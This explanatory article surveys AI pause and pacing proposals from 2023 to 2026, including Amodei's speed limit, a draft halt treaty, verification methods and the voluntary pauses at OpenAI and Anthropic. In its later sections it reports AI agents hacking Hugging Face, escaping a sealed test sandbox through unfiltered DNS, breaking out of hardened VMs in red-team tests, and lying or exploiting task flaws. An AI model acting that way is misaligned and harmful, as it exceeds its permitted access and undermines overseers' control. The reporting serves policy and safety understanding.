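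The European Commission has the strongest powers over frontier models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. These powers mostly affect what companies may sell, because the EU AI Act largely exempts research and development before a product reaches the market. The Commission could therefore block a model's sale in Europe more easily than it could stop its training. It has had these powers only since August 2026 and is not publicly known to have withdrawn a frontier model. No government is publicly known to have used a legal power to halt a frontier training run because of catastrophic risk.

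Privacy regulators have come closest, using laws written for other purposes. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about a month. In August 2024 Ireland's regulator went to court over the use of Europeans' public posts on X to train Grok, xAI's chatbot, and X agreed to suspend the practice. Neither case concerned AGI, and xAI could go on training with other data. But both regulators acted within months because they could already issue orders and have a court enforce them.

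## 2023–2026: calls for a pause, and what has been paused

Since 2023, tens of thousands of people have signed appeals to halt or slow AI development. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each voluntarily stopped some of their own training.

### What the appeals asked for

The best-known appeal is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published it on March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and in a way outsiders could verify. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. If the laboratories did not act quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

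No leading laboratory announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but did not promise to wait six months. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, and released it in December as a rival to GPT-4. Musk had set up xAI the same month the letter came out. A pause would have been hard to check, because OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation it had used to train GPT-4, so nobody outside the company knew exactly where the limit was.

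In October 2025 the same institute organized a much shorter statement, which set a condition instead of a date. According to Scher and colleagues, tens of thousands of people called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The ban would not apply to today's models. The statement did not say how to recognize a project to build superintelligence, or who would decide that scientists agreed.

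On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories wanted the world to be able to slow down, a more modest request than an immediate slowdown.

Dario Amodei borrowed the phrase that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which asked companies to slow the growth of their models' abilities without halting training. His reasons were that AI had been drastically speeding up AI research since about that summer and that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A second essay followed on November 30.

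| Appeal | What would stop or slow | For how long | What would set it off | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Nothing further; it was to start at once | The time has passed and shared safety rules are in place |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No fixed limit | Nothing further | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
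| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Automated AI development, once the tools exist | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Growth in the abilities of frontier models | Perhaps a year or two gained overall | AI speeding up AI research, and the Hugging Face hack | Outside evaluators confirm that companies have taken enough time over safety |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Use of a new model to build the next one; training of models with inadequate safeguards | 60 to 90 days per model; no fixed limit for inadequate safeguards | A significantly more capable model, or one that passes a set threshold | The wait ends, or the safeguards catch up |

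### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because researchers could not have done much with the extra time. The models of that year could barely act on their own, and learning about dangerous AI from them would have been like learning about human psychology from bacteria. By 2026, models could deceive people, cheat on tests and attack computers, so researchers had something to study. Critics of Katja Grace's essay had similarly argued in 2022 for saving a slowdown until later. The argument is a good one for laboratory research, but the signatories of 2023 also wanted time for governments, which could start writing laws without better models and took about three years to bring most of them into force.

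In the November essay, Amodei outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, summarizes its five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a frontier model or use one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside testers they license, examine the models, and the government can block a release or a training run.
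3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders work inside each company with the same access as employees, as bank supervisors do.
4. **A speed limit.** A company waits before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. **Pacing.** An agency blocks models whose abilities pass a threshold without matching gains in safety and security.

Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days to interrupt recursive self-improvement, in which each model is immediately used to develop its successor. If a company produced a significantly better model every six months, the wait would keep its newest model out of that work for a third to a half of the time. Progress would slow by less than that, because researchers could still use the previous model.

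For the fifth principle, Amodei had also considered limiting how much computing power companies use to make models more capable. Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers thresholds based on models' abilities, because they reward companies for making models safer. Parekh thinks these thresholds, combined with the power to block training, come close to a license to train, the most far-reaching idea in the essay.

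Amodei still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are large, and that developers can make it safe. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it no longer believed that safe AI was possible.

Only the argument about authoritarian states addresses whether a pause is feasible, and it also applies to pacing. Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months. If each wait shortened that lead by its full 60 to 90 days, two to six waits would use it up. Amodei hopes to protect the lead with export controls on chips while the United States seeks an agreement with China.

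The plan is also closer to a pause than Amodei makes it sound. If every American company's next model failed the safety test, the agency would have to block them all, and frontier training in the United States would stop until one passed.

### Replies from Washington, Beijing and the critics

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the September essay. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Altman also promised to admit embedded evaluators, while Hassabis thought parts of the plan needed more work. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the same day, but the companies did not ask for the same thing. Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which companies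 would raise only as safeguards are shown to work. By Parekh's account, they named no waiting period, enforcement or role for government.

The administration was unconvinced. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the warnings as meeting political intransigence in Washington. David Sacks replied in September that companies didn't need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). That is true of a company acting alone, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and Amodei had written that some useful kinds of coordination were legally difficult without government support.

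Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The term means that companies shape rules to serve themselves, usually at the expense of competitors. Anthropic could afford to comply, and the tighter export controls Amodei wants would hurt its Chinese rivals. But some details of the plan don't fit the charge well. The duties would not apply to companies far behind the frontier, and a company trying to capture its regulator would normally want one weak federal law to replace all state laws. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei asking instead for a federal law that sets a minimum and lets states go further.

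*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) contains nearly the reverse complaint. Karpf agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself, or letting Amodei set the pace while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares. White reports that Anthropic decided that month not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing, a decision that supported Karpf's point about voluntary oversight.

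Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, accused American companies of fearmongering and said China had no plans to slow down. But Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party through cyberattacks.

People who want a full halt think pacing is too weak. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far less likely and far smaller disasters. They also reject licensing because, they argue, nobody knows how to align a superintelligence with human values, including the regulators who would issue the licenses. As evidence, they point out that developers still cannot reliably stop current models from lying to users or exploiting flaws in their tasks, which should be easier.

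The main disagreement is therefore about how hard the safety problem is. Amodei thinks that a year or two of extra research on current models could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a halt lasting decades would let many people die whom better medicine could have saved. Scher and colleagues think the work may take decades, in which case a 90-day wait would change very little.

### A draft treaty for a full halt

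Scher and colleagues published a complete draft of an international agreement in November 2025. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council that other powerful states could join. People could go on using existing AI, but nobody could develop much more capable systems. The limits on training are:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |
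| From 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 | Free |

These limits would have required approval for GPT-3 (2020) and prohibited Google's PaLM (2022). Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations. They chose low limits because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and a limit set too high could be disastrous.

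To enforce them, the members would first find the world's AI chips, using purchase records, electricity use, intelligence agencies and informers, and then track new chips from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors would work there in person until engineers had built tamper-resistant controls into the chips.

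The chip limit helps enforce the training limits. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen of them running at half that speed would reach 10^22 operations in about two weeks, but would need about four years to reach 10^24. Someone with an unmonitored cluster of this size could therefore train small models illegally, but not large ones in any reasonable time.

Better algorithms would gradually make these limits less effective. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every 16 months, as OpenAI once found for image recognition, a model as good as R1 could be trained within the 10^24 limit by September 2027, 32 months after R1's release. The treaty would therefore also prohibit research that advances AI toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, such as methods for training one model across many scattered computers instead of in a large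 data center.

Members would offer countries that stayed out security and access to AI for permitted uses as incentives, and could put pressure on them through sanctions, visa bans and controls on chip exports. If necessary, members would disrupt a dangerous project. Scher and colleagues consider it essential to cover these countries. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last around six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause covering only the United States and China might hold for a couple of years.

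Scher and colleagues acknowledge the treaty's drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse some of their new powers. They also admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. Their answer to Sotala and Yampolskiy's doubts is therefore mainly technical. They show how willing countries could enforce a halt, but leave it to others to explain how countries might become willing.

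### Looking for forbidden research

Checking a ban on research is harder than checking a limit on chips. In a follow-up paper, Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cataloged 28 ways to do it:

| Target | Methods | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, spying, search warrants, sting operations | A small project leaves few traces |
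| Organizations that declare themselves | 12 | AI review of their code, resident auditors, approval of research plans | Inspectors must be sure they see all the work |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checks on training runs, chips that run only approved models | No use against hidden chips |
| Spread of research tools | 3 | Keeping AI systems that can do AI research from spreading | Limits the danger without detecting violations |

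The methods for known companies are the most convincing, because many have worked elsewhere. American regulators have kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and auditors could similarly work inside AI companies. An AI could also read all of a company's code and report only violations, which would keep trade secrets from the human inspectors. Carl Shulman proposed a similar machine inspector in 2009. Scher notes that inspectors would still need proof that the company had submitted all of its code and that nobody had tricked the AI reviewer or trained it to overlook something.

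The draft treaty is weakest at preventing secret research. Scher cites an earlier study which found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Nobody can reliably find every cluster that small, and the treaty would let people own twice as many chips without monitoring.

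Investigators would have to rely on people instead. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for the informer's family. International search warrants may be less useful than they seem, since no country has ever used the chemical weapons treaty's comparable right to inspect any site at short notice. Scher also lists lie detectors, though there is no good evidence that they work for screening.

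The problem is smaller than it first appears, because probably only a few tens of thousands of people can do research relevant to the frontier. Many ideas that work in small experiments also fail in large ones, so a secret group would eventually need more chips to find out which of its ideas worked at scale. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort spent on it to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level. If progress fell in proportion, an improvement that used to take 16 months would take between 13 and 133 years.

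However, that calculation assumes that people do the research. AI systems already do a growing share of it, and anyone who has a capable system can copy it. A secret project with a stolen model might not need many human researchers, the people most likely to inform on it. Inspectors could monitor AI systems more closely than would be acceptable with people, but only if they knew the systems existed. The longer governments wait to agree to a halt, the less they could rely on whistleblowers to enforce it.

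### How a halt would end

Anyone who proposes a temporary ban has to say when it would end, but Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found little earlier work on the question. Finke examined treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Most deal only with a country that wants to leave early.

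A good condition for lifting a halt is accurate, meaning countries meet it only when AI development has become safe enough. It is also easy to check, leaves governments some independence, and has worked in earlier treaties. These aims conflict. A fixed end date is very easy to check but unrelated to safety, and companies could spend the final year preparing for a sudden burst of development. A vote by a council of experts could be more accurate, but the experts might weigh extinction against unemployment differently from the governments that appointed them.

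Finke also considers a list of technical problems that researchers must solve before the ban is lifted, such as proving mathematically that an AI meets certain safety requirements. Everyone could see when the problems had been solved. But companies with a lot of money at stake would work to satisfy the wording, whether or not the result made AI safe, and other groups might try to keep the ban after the danger had passed. The "broad scientific consensus" in the superintelligence statement would be vulnerable to both kinds of pressure.

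Finke recommends combining a halt of fixed length with a new organization, set up by the members at the start, to work out the conditions for what comes next. The members could then raise the limit on training step by step instead of removing it all at once. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to build one. The same clause would let a member that had lost patience restart its own training within four months.

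This arrangement postpones the hardest decision, but that may be unavoidable. Negotiators in 2026 could not write a reliable safety test for machines that do not yet exist, and they might never sign anything if they had to agree on one first.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

OpenAI halted some of its training twice within about two months. After its models had hacked Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning on August 18, 2026, Axios reported that month.

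The other halt followed an incident on September 20, described in Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report whose title means "OpenAI again pauses frontier model training". An AI agent in a sealed test environment was supposed to look up information. It found that the environment did not properly filter DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and used the gap to reach a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it 3 minutes later.

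OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest generation of models and stopped letting them use tools. ChatGPT continued to work as usual. OpenAI decided never to restart the training run in which the escape had happened, even though that run already penalized such behavior. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

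Before resuming, OpenAI moved this training offline and had its strongest models attack the new barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks meant to be isolated. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported on October 23 that training had restarted. In November OpenAI said the pause had ended on October 1, after eleven days, but outsiders could not verify the start or end date.

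Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. He said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work.

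Anthropic also adopted a version of Amodei's speed limit. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone, and attributes the gap to competition and investor pressure. If a company produced a better model every six months, a 14-day wait would cover only about 8 percent of the time. The gap is a fair measure of how much caution one company thinks it can exercise alone, and it is the best reply to Sacks's advice that companies should simply slow down.

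| Case | Who decided | What stopped | How long | Did rivals stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 letter | Nobody | Nothing | – | – |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks | None announced a matching halt |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Eleven days | No joint halt; Anthropic had paused some nonessential training after incidents of its own |
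| Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, still in force in early December | None announced a matching delay |

Google DeepMind was not slowing down. According to Constantin, the company said the day before Amodei's announcement that AI's work on improving itself had made its Gemini models much better.

These cases count against the most pessimistic of the early arguments, that each developer will press on because somebody else would anyway. OpenAI abandoned a training run over an escape that did little damage, and Anthropic gave up at least six weeks though no accident had forced it to. But both companies chose their own terms, kept selling their existing products and could restart whenever they liked. Anthropic was also ahead, if Karpf is right, and in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues a team with a comfortable lead is best placed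 to be cautious.

Sotala and Yampolskiy argued against bans because they doubted that every country would join, that inspectors could catch cheats, and that an agreement could last. A few weeks of voluntary restraint by two American companies is almost no evidence on any of these points. The 2023 letter came closer to testing a collective pause, and it failed, but the companies had promised nothing and nobody had a way to check on them. No group of governments has yet tried a binding halt with inspections, so the prediction that one would fail is untested.

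### A hotline and a request about cryptography

The United States and China have at least begun to talk. In September 2026, around the time of a Chinese state visit, the White House announced steps toward a hotline on which the two countries would report AI incidents to each other. Amodei welcomed it in the November essay. A hotline doesn't restrict AI training or require either country to slow down. But it could help prevent a crisis if an AI from one country attacked computers in the other, and a treaty with inspections would need a similar channel.

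Governments have come closer to a halt in one narrow field. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Unreleased models at both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were withholding their methods. They did not announce a pause, so it is unclear whether they agreed to the request or how long a pause would last. The reports mention no similar request to other laboratories.

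This is close to Ray Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment and resembles the example of the 1918 influenza genome, where the danger also lay in publishing a discovery. Separating the research to give up from the rest is much easier here than usual, because a researcher generally knows whether a model is trying to break a cipher. The agency also had an obvious reason to act and only two companies to persuade.

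Keeping the knowledge from everyone else is harder, because the weaknesses are mathematical facts that another laboratory with a strong enough model could find without breaking any agreement. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing the research because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. Goldwasser did want researchers to disclose them carefully.

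A pause in cryptography research would also have a much clearer end than a halt to AGI. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the newer American encryption standards, and both plan to finish their own switch to them in the first half of 2027. Once everyone else has switched too, the discoveries will be far less dangerous, except to messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored.
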